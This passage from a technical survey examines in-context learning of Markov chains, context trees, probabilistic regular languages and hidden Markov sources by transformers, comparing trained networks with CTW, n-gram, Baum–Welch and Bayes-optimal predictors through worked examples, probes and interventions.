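CTW is Bayes-optimal for these test sequences, so the gap between the network's loss and CTW's is again an average KL divergence, here measured at every position. Using CTW with λ = 0.5 instead of 0.15 would add at most about 19 nats to the loss over the whole prompt, or 0.012 nats per token. A loss curve close to CTW's is therefore good evidence that the network adapts its context length, but weak evidence that it has learned the value of λ.

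Zhou and colleagues use two classical methods as references, Kneser–Ney smoothing with its discount tuned for the task, and prediction by partial matching (PPM), a compression method from 1984. PPM uses the longest context it has seen and reserves some probability for an "escape" to a shorter one. Suppose the maximum context length is two and the sequence so far is A B C A B B C. The context B C has occurred once before, followed by A, so the simplest version of PPM gives A a probability of 1/2 and the escape 1/2. To predict B, PPM has to escape from B C and then from C, each with probability 1/2. Single-token counts then give B 3/8, so its total probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/32.

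The two-layer transformers clearly beat Kneser–Ney, and PPM behaved much like Kneser–Ney but was generally less efficient. Neither Kneser–Ney nor PPM was designed for this prior. Once the longest contexts have occurred a few times, both methods rely mainly on them, even where a shorter context would be enough. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap late in the prompt chiefly to this use of a nearly fixed order, since differences in smoothing matter less by then. If the maximum context length is set below the depth of the tree, the loss levels off above the optimum.

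The transformers' advantage over Kneser–Ney shows that they do more than use the longest available context, but not how close they are to the best adaptive method. With λ = 0.15, a tree averages 118 leaves, compared with 243 for a full tree of depth five, so ignoring the tree roughly doubles the number of rows to estimate. CTW with a deliberately wrong λ, or a mixture of orders with trained weights, would be a harder baseline to beat.

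### Why counts need the feed-forward layers

Attention-only networks did considerably worse than CTW and the full four-layer transformer, although attention alone is enough for chains of a known order. Restricting each layer to one head also reduced performance, both in a complete two-layer transformer and in a three-layer one without feed-forward layers (MLPs). Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that softmax discards.

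An attention head returns an average, so it gives the same frequencies whether three of four matching positions hold an A or 30 of 40 do. When the order is known, the number of matches is needed only for smoothing, which hardly matters on long prompts. The number matters much more when the context tree is unknown, because 40 observations are far better evidence than four of whether a context needs its own row of transition probabilities.

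Zhou and colleagues show that attention can recover the counts indirectly from the tokens that came before a context as well as those that came after it. If A makes up 40% of a 200-token sequence and B precedes A in 25% of cases, the context B A has occurred about 200 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 20 times. Attention supplies the two fractions, and the MLP can perform the nonlinear step of multiplying them. A model could also infer the counts from a beginning-of-sequence token, whose share of the attention falls as matches accumulate, but turning that share into evidence for or against a tree would still take a nonlinear step.

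The optimal prediction after a given prompt is a weighted average over the D + 1 contexts that end the prompt, from the empty context to the longest:

P(m | x) = Σₗ ωₗ · (N(uₗ, m) + α) / (N(uₗ) + α|V|)

Zhou and colleagues prove a formula for the ratio of neighbouring weights that suits a transformer, because it gives the whole distribution at once instead of one calculation for each possible next token:

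ωₗ / ωₗ₋₁ = (1 − λ) · Pₑ(uₗ) · ∏ P_w(v) / Pₑ(uₗ₋₁)

The product runs over the siblings v of uₗ, the contexts that differ from it only in their oldest token. A node at the maximum depth cannot branch, so the right side is also divided by λ there. In the worked example, the ratios are 0.76 for A over the empty context and 3.33 for A A over A.

Their construction computes these weights with D + 2 layers:

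1. The first layer copies the D preceding tokens to each position, with one head for each distance.
2. The second layer has one head for each context length from 0 to D. Each head finds earlier matches and collects the frequencies of the tokens before and after them. The MLP turns these into counts, add-α estimates and values of log Pₑ.
3. The remaining D layers move up the tree one level at a time. Each has one head per token in the vocabulary, which fetches log P_w for a sibling context from an earlier position where that context was current.
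4. The output layer combines the estimates with the resulting weights.

For trees of depth five, this takes seven layers, but a trained two-layer network came close to CTW. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the statistics available after the second layer are enough for an MLP to approximate the weights. The missing layers would supply information about sibling contexts. In the example, a two-layer network at A A has the counts for the empty context, A and A A. Subtracting the counts for A from those for the empty context gives the counts of what followed B. These counts don't show that the token after B depended on the token before B, which is part of the evidence for a branching tree.

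To test the suggestion, the researchers fixed the attention parts of the first two layers to match the construction, trained only the final MLP and output layer, and varied which statistics the MLP received. The loss curves were close together, but performance got worse as the MLP received less information about counts. Supplying the counts directly gave almost the same result as supplying the frequencies of preceding tokens, which supports the claim that these frequencies serve mainly to recover counts. The ordinary two-layer transformer performed most like the versions with full count information.

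These results show that path counts are enough for good predictions, but the trained network may not compute the same weights, since several rules for combining the counts could have similar losses. Attention maps from the trained networks give some further support. Some heads in the first two layers attend at fixed short distances, as copying requires, although a few spread their attention over several neighbouring positions. In later layers, one head attends to exactly the positions where the preceding three tokens match the current ones, and other heads do the same for other lengths. The weights on the matches vary somewhat, but the construction makes them equal. A direct test would change the count information inside a trained network and check whether its predictions move towards shorter contexts by the amount CTW implies.

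### Choosing which past tokens matter

Context trees always use an unbroken run of recent tokens. In other Markov chains, the next token might depend on the token three places back but not on the two nearer ones. The network then has to infer the relevant distances, or lags, from the prompt.

*Selective Induction Heads*, by D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), studies sequences whose dependence on past tokens varies. It describes a circuit that selects the correct dependence structure from the prompt, and constructs a three-layer transformer that implements this circuit. The paper proves that the transformer's predictions approach the maximum-likelihood solution as the evidence grows. *How transformers learn causal structures in-context*, by Jianzhe Wei and colleagues, addresses how such structures are learned.

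D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, allow several lags to matter at once. Their source has one transition matrix π, shared by all sequences, and a weight w_g for each of G lags:

P(xₜ₊₁ = m | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σ_g w_g · π(m | xₜ₊₁₋g)

At each step, the source in effect picks a lag at random and applies the transition matrix π to the token at that distance. The lag weights are drawn anew for every sequence from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, so the network can store π in its own weights but must infer the lag weights from the prompt. With five tokens and four lags, the source has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for a general order-4 chain.

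The Bayes-optimal predictor replaces each w_g with its posterior mean. This has no simple formula, because the prompt does not reveal which lag produced each token. D'Angelo and Flammarion approximate it with one step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to weights that sum to 1. For each token in the prompt, the method calculates the probability that each lag was responsible, assuming that all lags are equally likely beforehand:

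r_s(g) = π(x_s | x_s₋g) / Σₕ π(x_s | x_s₋ₕ)

It then averages these probabilities over the prompt and makes the estimated weight of lag g proportional to exp(β · average of r(g)), where β is a learned constant.

Three attention layers with one head each can do this exactly. In the first layer, the score for each recent token is log π(x_s | x_s₋g), so softmax performs the division and the attention weights equal the probabilities r_s(g). The second layer averages these probabilities over the prompt. The third uses the averages, multiplied by β, as its attention scores for the last G tokens, and the output map applies π to the result.

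In a small example, the approximation is close after one informative token but less accurate after four. The example has two possible tokens, two lags and a matrix π that repeats a token with probability 0.9, and it again uses the sequence A A B B A A B B A A. A token is informative about the lags only if the two tokens before it differ, which first happens at the fourth position. With the step size for which D'Angelo and Flammarion prove agreement to first order, the one-step estimate of the weight of lag 1 is then 0.630, and the exact posterior mean is 0.633. By the end of the sequence, four tokens have been informative, all favouring lag 1, and the one-step estimate is 0.89 while the posterior mean is 0.81.

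For longer prompts, the construction reduces the step size in proportion to the length, which prevents such overconfidence but introduces another error. The averages always lie between 0 and 1, so no estimated weight can be more than e^β times another. If only one lag matters, the posterior mean eventually gives the other lags almost no weight, but the one-step estimate never does.

D'Angelo and Flammarion report that the predictions, attention patterns and stored transition matrices of trained transformers closely match the construction. Deeper networks perform about as well as several steps of mirror descent. A few more steps bring the estimate much closer to the posterior mean, but continuing until convergence gives the maximum-likelihood weights, which predict less well.

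## In-context learning of probabilistic regular languages

The random chains and context trees so far all have a maximum context length, even when the network has to infer it from the prompt. A probabilistic finite automaton need not have one. It has a finite set of states, and at each step it follows one of the arrows out of its current state to the next state and outputs the token on that arrow. The sets of strings that finite automata can produce are the regular languages. A predictor sees the tokens but not the states, so it has to infer the current state from the tokens.

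### Why a fixed context can fail

The following automaton starts in state 1.

| State | Token | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/2 | 3 |
| 1 | B | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a probabilistic automaton outputs a random series of the pairs A C and B B. After C B B, it has just finished a pair, so A and B are equally likely. After C B B B, it is halfway through a pair, so the next token must be B. The context for a trigram estimator is B B in both cases, so it gives the same prediction. A longer context doesn't solve the problem, because a long enough run of Bs fills any fixed window, and the right prediction depends on whether the length of the run is odd or even. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the general point that n-gram predictors have no access to the hidden state,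 so no value of n is large enough to solve every problem of this kind.

N-grams can still predict this source well. With unlimited data, the best order-2 predictor gives A a probability of 1/3 after B B, and its average regret is 0.065 nats per token. The regret falls to 0.033 nats at order 4 and 0.004 at order 10, because long runs of Bs are rare. An n-gram estimator is a good approximation whenever the last few tokens nearly always determine the state.

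### The RegBench experiments

In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) use their benchmark, RegBench, to train networks to continue strings from automata that the networks have not seen before.

1. Draw a number of states from 4 to 12 and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols.
2. Give each state one to four outgoing arrows, with different symbols and different destinations. No arrow leads back to the state it left.
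3. Merge any states that allow exactly the same continuations, and give all the arrows out of a state equal probability.
4. Generate 10 to 20 strings of 1 to 50 symbols, each beginning in the start state, and join them with a separator.

The average prompt has 382 tokens. No two transitions out of a state share a symbol, so a predictor that knew the automaton could track its state exactly, but the network has to infer the automaton from the prompt. The training sets contain between 150 and 40,000 prompts, and the networks go through them 200 or 400 times, so they are trained on a fixed set of automata. The 500 test prompts come from other automata.

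One measure of performance is accuracy, the proportion of positions where the network's most probable symbol is one the automaton allows. The other is total variation distance, which is half the L1 deviation and so runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy is the weaker test. On the three-state automaton above, a bigram predictor reaches 100% accuracy without tracking the automaton's state, because B is always allowed after B, but its total variation distance from the true probabilities is 0.125.

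Akyürek and colleagues compare ten architectures:

- the transformer;
- two variants with linear attention, RetNet and the linear transformer;
- four recurrent models, LSTM, RWKV, GLA and Mamba;
- three convolutional models, S4, H3 and Hyena.

Transformers did clearly better than the other architectures on both measures and across training-set sizes. Most of the others did worse than simple n-gram estimators unless they had a very large training set. With 2,500 training prompts, the transformer's distance from the true probabilities was 0.20, compared with 0.39 for RetNet and 0.62 for GLA. No architecture learned much with one layer. Adding layers kept improving the transformer, while the other models began to overfit.

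Associative recall, an easier task in which the network retrieves the symbol paired with an earlier one, did not reveal these differences. Every architecture except S4 succeeded with 5,000 training examples.

The ranking differs from that of Bondaschi and colleagues, whose one-layer Mamba did better than transformers on two-token chains. One possible reason is that recurrent models have limited memory, which matters more here because an alphabet of up to 18 symbols produces many more contexts. The smaller, repeated training sets may also have favoured transformers.

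### Distance from the reference predictors

The Bayes-optimal predictor would average the predictions of all possible automata, weighting each by its posterior probability. Akyürek and colleagues know of no efficient general algorithm for this, so they compare the transformer with other predictors.

The n-gram estimator is a back-off model that takes its counts from the prompt. A padding symbol is added to each string, and the model reserves that symbol's share of the probability for unseen continuations. This worked slightly better than adding 1 to each count.

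A second predictor combines counts from the prompt using a small feed-forward network trained on the same prompts as the transformer. Its only inputs are how often each symbol appears in the prompt and how often each symbol followed earlier occurrences of the last token and of the last two tokens. The network can learn how much weight to give each of these statistics.

The third method uses the Baum–Welch algorithm to estimate the automaton itself. The algorithm starts with guessed probabilities and calculates from them how likely each state was at each position. It then treats these values as fractional counts, re-estimates the probabilities from them, and repeats. No round lowers the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm can settle on a poor local optimum. Akyürek and colleagues give it up to 144 hidden states, one for each ordered pair of automaton states. They also rule out impossible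 transitions, which improved its accuracy significantly.

The comparison measures distances from the 12-layer transformer, using the first 100 tokens of the test prompts and networks trained on 2,500 prompts.

| Compared with | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Learned combination of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| Trigram estimator with back-off | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

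A two-layer transformer was closer to the bigram estimator (0.20) than to the trigram estimator (0.25).

The transformer's predictions do resemble n-gram predictions, but the larger distances in the table are weak evidence of whether it infers the automaton's state. A hundred tokens make about four strings, too few to reveal most of an automaton, so the Bayes-optimal predictor would also be far from the true probabilities. Baum–Welch is a poor substitute for that predictor. It must fit roughly 3,500 free probabilities, while a typical automaton in the benchmark has eight states and twenty transitions. It also doesn't assume that the automata are small or that all transitions out of a state are equally likely, both of which a network could learn from training.

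All transitions that exist from a given state have the same probability. Suppose the context identifies the state for certain, and A has followed that state three times and B once. Raw frequencies give 0.75 and 0.25, but A and B must be equally likely, and the only uncertainty is how many other symbols can follow. Under the benchmark's prior, the Bayes-optimal prediction is 0.40 for each, with 0.20 left for the remaining symbols. The learned combination can pick up this rule from training but the back-off estimator cannot, which may partly explain why the learned combination is closer to the transformer. Akyürek and colleagues suggest instead that the transformer has an implicit smoothing mechanism. The transformer's predictions for symbols with unequal counts would help to separate the two explanations.

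### Attention and probes

Akyürek and colleagues also examine the attention heads in an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attend to the previous token, so together they can bring in the two preceding tokens. The head in layer 5 then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. Akyürek and colleagues call such heads n-gram heads. This is the counting circuit described earlier, spread over more layers.

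The head did not appear to select tokens that the automaton had output from the same state. This is evidence against one form of state tracking, because a predictor that tracked the state would combine evidence from every context that leads to that state. However, the plots cover only thirty positions of a single example. They show where the head could collect trigram statistics, but a further experiment would be needed to show that the predictions depend on them.

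The second kind of evidence comes from probes, small networks that Akyürek and colleagues train to predict a quantity from another network's internal vectors. Every architecture encoded single-symbol frequencies fairly well. Transformers encoded the frequencies of bigram and trigram continuations much better than the other architectures, but had no clear advantage on raw counts. One would expect this from attention, which returns averages.

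Another probe took the vectors from two positions and predicted whether the automaton had been in the same state at both. Transformers did better on this too. The probes therefore support both accounts, and the two quantities are hard to separate because the last two symbols often determine the state. A useful control would be to predict the state from those symbols alone and see how much adding the transformer's vectors improves the prediction. Even then, a probe can only show that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

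### Adding n-gram heads to other models

If n-gram statistics explain the transformer's advantage, supplying them to weaker models should close the gap. Akyürek and colleagues add n-gram heads for contexts of one, two and three tokens to models trained on 2,500 prompts. Each head divides its attention equally among the exact matches of its context. This rule is fixed, so training adjusts only how the model uses the resulting average.

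| Model | Distance from true probabilities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.392 | 80.0% |
| RetNet, one-token contexts | 0.310 | 81.4% |
| RetNet, one and two tokens | 0.229 | 92.5% |
| RetNet, one to three tokens | 0.217 | 94.0% |
| GLA | 0.624 | 52.6% |
| GLA, one-token contexts | 0.302 | 81.9% |
| GLA, one and two tokens | 0.211 | 92.9% |
| GLA, one to three tokens | 0.207 | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 0.203 | 92.6% |

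Heads with two-token contexts bring both models close to the transformer, and three-token contexts add little. This shows that finding and averaging matches is enough for good performance on the benchmark, but not that the transformer works the same way. Testing that would require disabling the transformer's matching heads and checking whether its predictions then match those based on a shorter context.

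The heads also help on ordinary text. Akyürek and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public text collection. They replaced the second and the second-to-last layer with groups of three n-gram heads without changing the number of parameters. The perplexity of a Llama-style transformer fell by 6.7%, from 16.96 to 15.82, or 0.07 nats per token. RetNet's perplexity fell by 4.2% and GLA's by 2.6%. GLA improved by only 0.7% when all its added heads used one-token contexts, so the longer contexts matter.

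The transformer had the weakest baseline of the three, and even with the added heads it did slightly worse than unmodified GLA (15.65). Akyürek and colleagues did not test larger models or longer training, either of which might let a transformer learn better heads on its own.

A model can also improve in this way even if it already has such heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component to transformers and tests them on repeated random sequences. At 128 tokens, the modified models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models, yet they copied better. The added component handled copying that the standard models spread across many heads.

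### Do these automata require state tracking?

Akyürek and colleagues do not report how often their automata need more than two or three tokens of context, but the sampling procedure allows a rough estimate. With eight states and eleven symbols, the middle of both ranges, each state allows 2.5 symbols on average, so a symbol emitted from one state is also possible from about 1.6 of the other seven states. Two given symbols in a row are possible from only 0.36 of those seven, and three from 0.08. In a typical automaton, the last two or three symbols therefore usually identify the state, so the benchmark favours n-grams.

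Small alphabets are harder because more states can produce the same series of symbols. With twelve states and four symbols, about 2.7 of the eleven other states can produce a given series of three symbols. Reporting the results by alphabet size would show whether the transformer still resembles a trigram estimator when the alphabet is small.

Even where short contexts identify the state, a predictor that tracked the state would use the data better, because an n-gram estimator splits the evidence about a state among all the contexts that lead to it. In the first 100 tokens, each of a typical automaton's roughly 50 two-symbol paths occurs about twice, but each state occurs about twelve times.

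Longer dependencies would separate the two hypotheses more clearly. On the three-state automaton, the probability of A is 0 after C and nine Bs, but 1/2 after C and ten Bs. Every n-gram estimator with a context of up to nine tokens gives the same prediction in both cases. Such runs are rare in random prompts and hardly affect the average distance, so experimenters would have to select them. If a network predicted both cases correctly, that would rule out short contexts. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a network might track the state over short runs but not long ones.

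Later papers that use RegBench do not make this comparison. *ZeroS* (2026) uses it to compare architectures and draws automata from the same size ranges. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trains on 100 automata and finds that performance falls as the strings get longer. It attributes the drop to the larger n-gram distribution that the network has to approximate, but longer strings could also make it harder to track the automaton's state.

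*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers that gain layers during training, or apply the same two layers repeatedly, come closer to the true probabilities on new automata than a standard 12-layer transformer. Their advantage is largest around the fourth string. The standard transformer's resemblance to n-grams may partly reflect how it was trained, since other transformers can do better on the same prompts.

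When a transformer is trained on strings from a single automaton, whether it represents the automaton's states depends on the language. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trains on three such languages. For two, the network reached perfect accuracy and its internal vectors separated the states. For the third, it stopped at 98.3% and the vectors for different states were mixed together, so high accuracy did not guarantee that the states were separated.

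### Hidden Markov sources

In a hidden Markov model, the same token can lead to several states, so even a predictor that knows all the probabilities cannot always tell which state the source is in. The best it can do is keep a probability for each state, known as the belief state. After each token x, it updates its belief b by

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) · P(x, j | i)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that the source, in state i, outputs x and moves to state j. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how such beliefs appear in linear form inside transformers and recurrent networks trained on hidden Markov data. The evidence on in-context learning comes mostly from language models trained on ordinary text, which may not behave like the small networks of Akyürek and colleagues.

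In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 kinds of hidden Markov source, with prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. The models approached the accuracy of a predictor that knows the source, most reliably when the source was fairly predictable and its hidden states changed quickly. In the paper's main example, with eight states and eight tokens, the language model outperformed Baum–Welch and all the n-gram estimators. The best n-gram estimator in that example was the bigram, because trigram counts were too sparse.

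A predictor may need only a limited context, because the influence of an earlier state shrinks roughly as λᵏ after k steps, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the hidden chain's transition matrix. After ten steps, this factor is about 0.001 if λ is 0.5, but about 0.35 if λ is 0.9. Dai and colleagues confirm that when λ is small, a predictor that knows the source but sees only recent tokens does almost as well as one that uses the whole sequence.

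In a later paper, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for the procedure inside the models. They compare 12 language models with several algorithms on 75 kinds of source. They could confidently exclude only Baum–Welch, and no algorithm matched the models everywhere. Like ordinary n-grams, their "soft n-gram" predictors use only the last few tokens, but they fit a prediction rule to the prompt instead of looking up counts. In the simplest version, each recent token contributes separately to the scores for the next token. With a vocabulary of four tokens and a context of four tokens, this takes 16 input features, whereas an ordinary n-gram table has 256 contexts.

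To test which quantities affect a Qwen model's predictions, Dai and colleagues replace the part of its internal vector that encodes a quantity with the value from a different prompt, then check whether the model's prediction changes to match. On a source with noisy outputs and slowly changing states, a probe could easily read the bigram prediction from the model, but altering it had almost no effect. Altering the soft n-gram prediction had a much stronger effect. On a source where the latest token nearly identifies the state, altering either prediction was effective. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations over a finite window, even when a longer memory would predict better.

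The same experiments provide some support for state tracking, because altering the encoded belief state also changed the predictions on both sources. This intervention failed in the earliest layers on the noisy source, although a probe could already read the belief there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable but the intervention never worked. These failures are a reason for caution about the probe results of Akyürek and colleagues, who did not test whether altering the encoded information changed the predictions.

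*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for belief states. The researchers gave six language models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov sources, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief state with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of source, the probes recovered more of the belief than the next-token probabilities contain. Replacing the encoded belief at the last ten positions moved the predictions towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

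Balcells and colleagues find that the models' internal vectors often contain enough information for better predictions than the models make. Going by the medians for each family of source, the main model's predictions were about as accurate as those of the best predictor limited to the last three to five tokens. The paper stresses that equal accuracy does not imply the same mechanism, since a model that tracks beliefs with slightly wrong probabilities could lose as much accuracy as one that uses only the last four tokens.

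The two accounts overlap, because a predictor can approximate the belief state from recent tokens when the influence of older tokens fades quickly. One control compares the model's internal vectors on genuine sequences with those on sequences where each token depends at most on the one before. The vectors from genuine sequences encode the full belief better for most sources. This is evidence against the model using only one token of context, but not against it using four or five. Balcells and colleagues can also change the encoded belief without changing the next-token probabilities it implies. The change affects later layers, but whether it affects predictions of later tokens is unresolved.

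## Tests on shared structure and unfamiliar sources

When the rows of a Markov chain are independent, the Bayes-optimal prediction depends only on what has followed the current context, so any network that finds earlier occurrences of that context and smooths the counts sensibly will come close to it. Two kinds of test are more demanding. In the first, the rows share unknown parameters, so the best prediction also uses evidence from other contexts. In the second, the test source lies outside the training prior, so the predictor that was optimal in training makes particular mistakes, and a network that had learned some other good rule would probably make different ones.

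In earlier experiments, D'Angelo and colleagues trained on related rows but had no exact optimum for comparison, and Deora and colleagues tested networks on orders absent from training, comparing them with raw frequencies. In a preprint of October 2026, Feder and Urbanke compute the Bayes-optimal prediction for several sources with shared structure and use it as the reference in both kinds of test. They call it the informed Bayesian predictor because it uses the source family and the prior but not the parameters of the current sequence.

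### Evidence from other contexts

Suppose a chain has four tokens that each stand for a pair of bits: A is 00, B is 01, C is 10 and D is 11. Each bit follows its own two-state Markov chain with uniformly drawn rows. The sequence so far is

C A B A C A B A D

D has not occurred before, so Laplace's rule on the four tokens gives each of them a probability of 1/4. But the first bit has been 1 twice before, in C, and a 0 followed both times, so Laplace's rule for that bit gives 0 a probability of 3/4. The second bit was 1 in both Bs, and a 0 followed each time, so the probability of 0 is again 3/4. Multiplying the two predictions gives 9/16 for A, 3/16 each for B and C, and 1/16 for D. A predictor that guessed uniformly would lose 0.38 bits on average.

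The general formula for the probability of a sequence x is

P(x) = average over h of [P(x₁ | h) · ∏ᵤ P(continuations of u | h)]

where h stands for everything the rows share and the product runs over contexts u. If the rows share nothing, the average splits into a separate factor for each context, and with Dirichlet rows the result is add-α smoothing. Otherwise the average comes after the product. Counts from every row then change the weight of each possible h, and through it the prediction for the current row.

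### Six kinds of source

All the sources except the coins are order-1 chains. Each row of their transition matrices is drawn from a prior with depth L, by multiplying L uniformly drawn distributions over the tokens entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to 1. Depth 0 gives the uniform distribution, depth 1 gives a uniformly drawn row, and greater depths give rows that favour a few tokens.

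| Source | Tokens | Fixed throughout training | New for each sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | The prior on the bias: either 0.2 or 0.8, or uniform | The bias |
| Product, known encoding | 64 | Which pair of eight-valued coordinates each token stands for | A depth and a transition matrix for each coordinate |
| Product, hidden encoding | 16 | The sizes of the two coordinates, 2 and 8 | Which pair each token stands for, and both matrices |
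| Uniform base | 64 | A uniform base distribution | One depth for all rows, and the rows |
| Shared base | 64 | The form of the base distribution, a power law | Its steepness, the order of the tokens, the depth and the rows |
| Pooled | 64 | The three 64-token families above | The family and its parameters |

In the shared-base source, each row is the base distribution multiplied by the row's own random vector and rescaled, so a token that is common after one context is likely to be common after others. In the uniform-base source, the rows share only their depth, which makes this source a useful control.

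### How much structure the networks learn

Feder and Urbanke train transformers with two, four and eight layers and up to 26 million parameters on sequences of about 1,000 tokens (about 256 for the coins). They measure regret in bits. When the test sequences come from the full training prior, the gap in regret between the network and the informed predictor equals an average divergence between their predictions, by the identity derived earlier.

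A more specific prior helps the coin networks almost exactly as much as it helps the Bayesian predictors. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the network trained on only those two values has a total loss over 256 predictions that is 2.293 bits lower than that of the network trained on all biases. The difference between the two Bayesian predictors is 2.290 bits.

A two-layer transformer also does fairly well when the encoding is known. Its largest gap to the informed predictor is 0.124 bits, after 32 tokens, and the gap is below 0.01 bits by 1,024 tokens. With four layers, the largest gap is just under 0.05 bits.

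The hidden encoding is much harder, because the network has to discover from each prompt which tokens share a coordinate.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 tokens (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 |
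| Laplace's rule on 16 separate tokens | – | 0.124 |
| Informed predictor | – | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks end with regret close to that of the Bayesian bigram estimator that ignores the pairs. That estimator has to learn 240 free probabilities, compared with 58 for a predictor that has found the encoding. The networks could still be using some of the pair structure while making other errors that offset the gain. With more training, one run does slightly better than Laplace's rule. It could be using the pairs, or it could be smoothing better within each row, since the rows of a product source are not uniform draws over 16 tokens.

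The eight-layer result is much clearer, because no fixed smoothing of separate rows is likely to cut the regret by two thirds, and the networks come within about 0.002 bits of the informed predictor. That predictor sums over 259,459,200 possible encodings. Not being given the encoding adds 27.5 bits to its total loss over the sequence, close to the maximum of log₂ 259,459,200 ≈ 27.95. By the end of the sequence, the true encoding usually has most of the posterior probability. The eight-layer networks lose a further 9.6 and 8.5 bits over the same predictions, mostly in the middle of the prompt. They are still over 0.02 bits behind the informed predictor after 256 tokens.

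A plausible reason for needing more layers is that the task has several steps. A network must first count what followed each token, then compare these counts to find tokens that share a coordinate, and then combine the evidence. Feder and Urbanke offer this as a hypothesis and do not examine attention patterns. The deeper networks were also wider, and the eight-layer ones had a different learning-rate schedule, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth.

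On the shared-base source, two-layer networks have gaps of up to 0.22 bits after 64 tokens, while the eight-layer networks stay below 0.007 bits at every depth tested. On the uniform-base source, four layers reduce the largest gap from 0.087 to about 0.04 bits.

The pooled networks also have to infer the family. After four tokens, the gap is about 0.02 bits with two layers and 0.003 to 0.005 bits with four layers. At any depth above 0, both the uniform-base and the shared-base family can produce every transition matrix without zeros. Even an endless sequence may therefore not be enough to identify its family, so the networks are sometimes right to remain undecided.

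### Four further predictions

For the remaining tests, Feder and Urbanke keep the trained weights and the informed predictor's prior fixed. They first work out how the informed predictor should behave, then measure the transformer.

**Permuted labels.** A network trained on the known encoding receives sequences from a product source whose 64 labels have been shuffled. The source is as predictable as before, but under the old encoding its two coordinates U and V no longer follow independent chains. The informed predictor can learn only how each coordinate depends on its own previous value, so its regret never falls below

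H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

Here H is entropy and a prime marks the next value. The first two terms together are the loss of the best product of two chains, and the last is the loss of a predictor that uses the true transition matrix. The regret of a general bigram counter would have no such floor and would keep falling as the prompt grew.

At depth 4, the two-layer transformer has a regret of 2.309 bits after 1,024 tokens, only 0.010 bits more than the informed predictor's 2.299. The direct divergence between their predictions is below 0.005 bits. The formula gives a lower average of 2.237 bits, but it applies to infinitely long prompts.

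The regrets at depth 1 are even closer, at 1.040 and 1.039 bits, but this agreement is weaker evidence. Uniform guessing would have a regret of about 1.045 bits there, so almost any predictor with near-uniform probabilities would match. At depth 4, by contrast, uniform guessing would have a regret of about 2.89 bits.

On shorter prompts, the two-layer network is worse than the informed predictor. After 32 tokens, its regret is 0.32 bits higher at depth 1 and 0.21 bits higher at depth 4. Four-layer networks reduce these gaps to about 0.09 and 0.06 bits.

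**A change of matrix.** In this test, the sequence begins as an ordinary product source, and after 256 tokens one or both coordinates get a new transition matrix. The informed predictor keeps its old counts because its prior does not allow for changes. Its regret is the sum of one term per coordinate, so changing both matrices should add exactly twice as much expected regret as changing one.

At depth 4 and 1,024 tokens, one new matrix adds 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret. Two new matrices add 0.350 bits, which is well within sampling error of the 0.345 obtained by doubling the unrounded figure for one. The theory predicts only the factor of two, since the 0.173 was measured on the transformer. As Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that handles the coordinates separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling, whatever its smoothing rule. The total regret after both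 changes is a better test of whether the transformer agrees with the informed predictor, and it is 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the informed predictor.

When the current token appears for the first time, its row has no counts. The uniform prediction is optimal for the uniform-base source, but on the shared-base source a predictor can use the other rows to estimate which tokens are generally common. With depth 1 and 64 tokens, the informed predictor's loss on the shared-base source is 0.799 bits lower than that of uniform guessing, and an eight-layer transformer's is 0.793 bits lower. The network trained on the uniform-base source stays within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform prediction.

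A predictor based on single-token frequencies would explain part of the first result. It is close to the optimum at low depths, but at depth 8 and 64 tokens it is 0.21 bits worse than the informed predictor, while the two transformer runs are only about 0.01 bits worse. The depth 8 comparison uses only 57 sequences. On the uniform-base source, the same frequencies would be misleading and add 0.34 bits of loss at depth 1. The networks therefore use other contexts only after training on a family where those contexts help.

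If B followed A earlier, a predictor can copy that pattern by raising the probability of B at the next A. On the shared-base source, copying helps at depths greater than 0, but it is a mistake at depth 0, where all rows are identical and only token frequencies matter.

Feder and Urbanke measure how much token order helps prediction by training a second network on the same sequences, with every token after the first shuffled. This network can learn frequencies but not transitions. On ordered test sequences at depth 3, the ordinary network does better than the second by 0.263 bits after 64 tokens. The corresponding difference between the informed predictor and a Bayesian predictor limited to frequencies is 0.262 bits.

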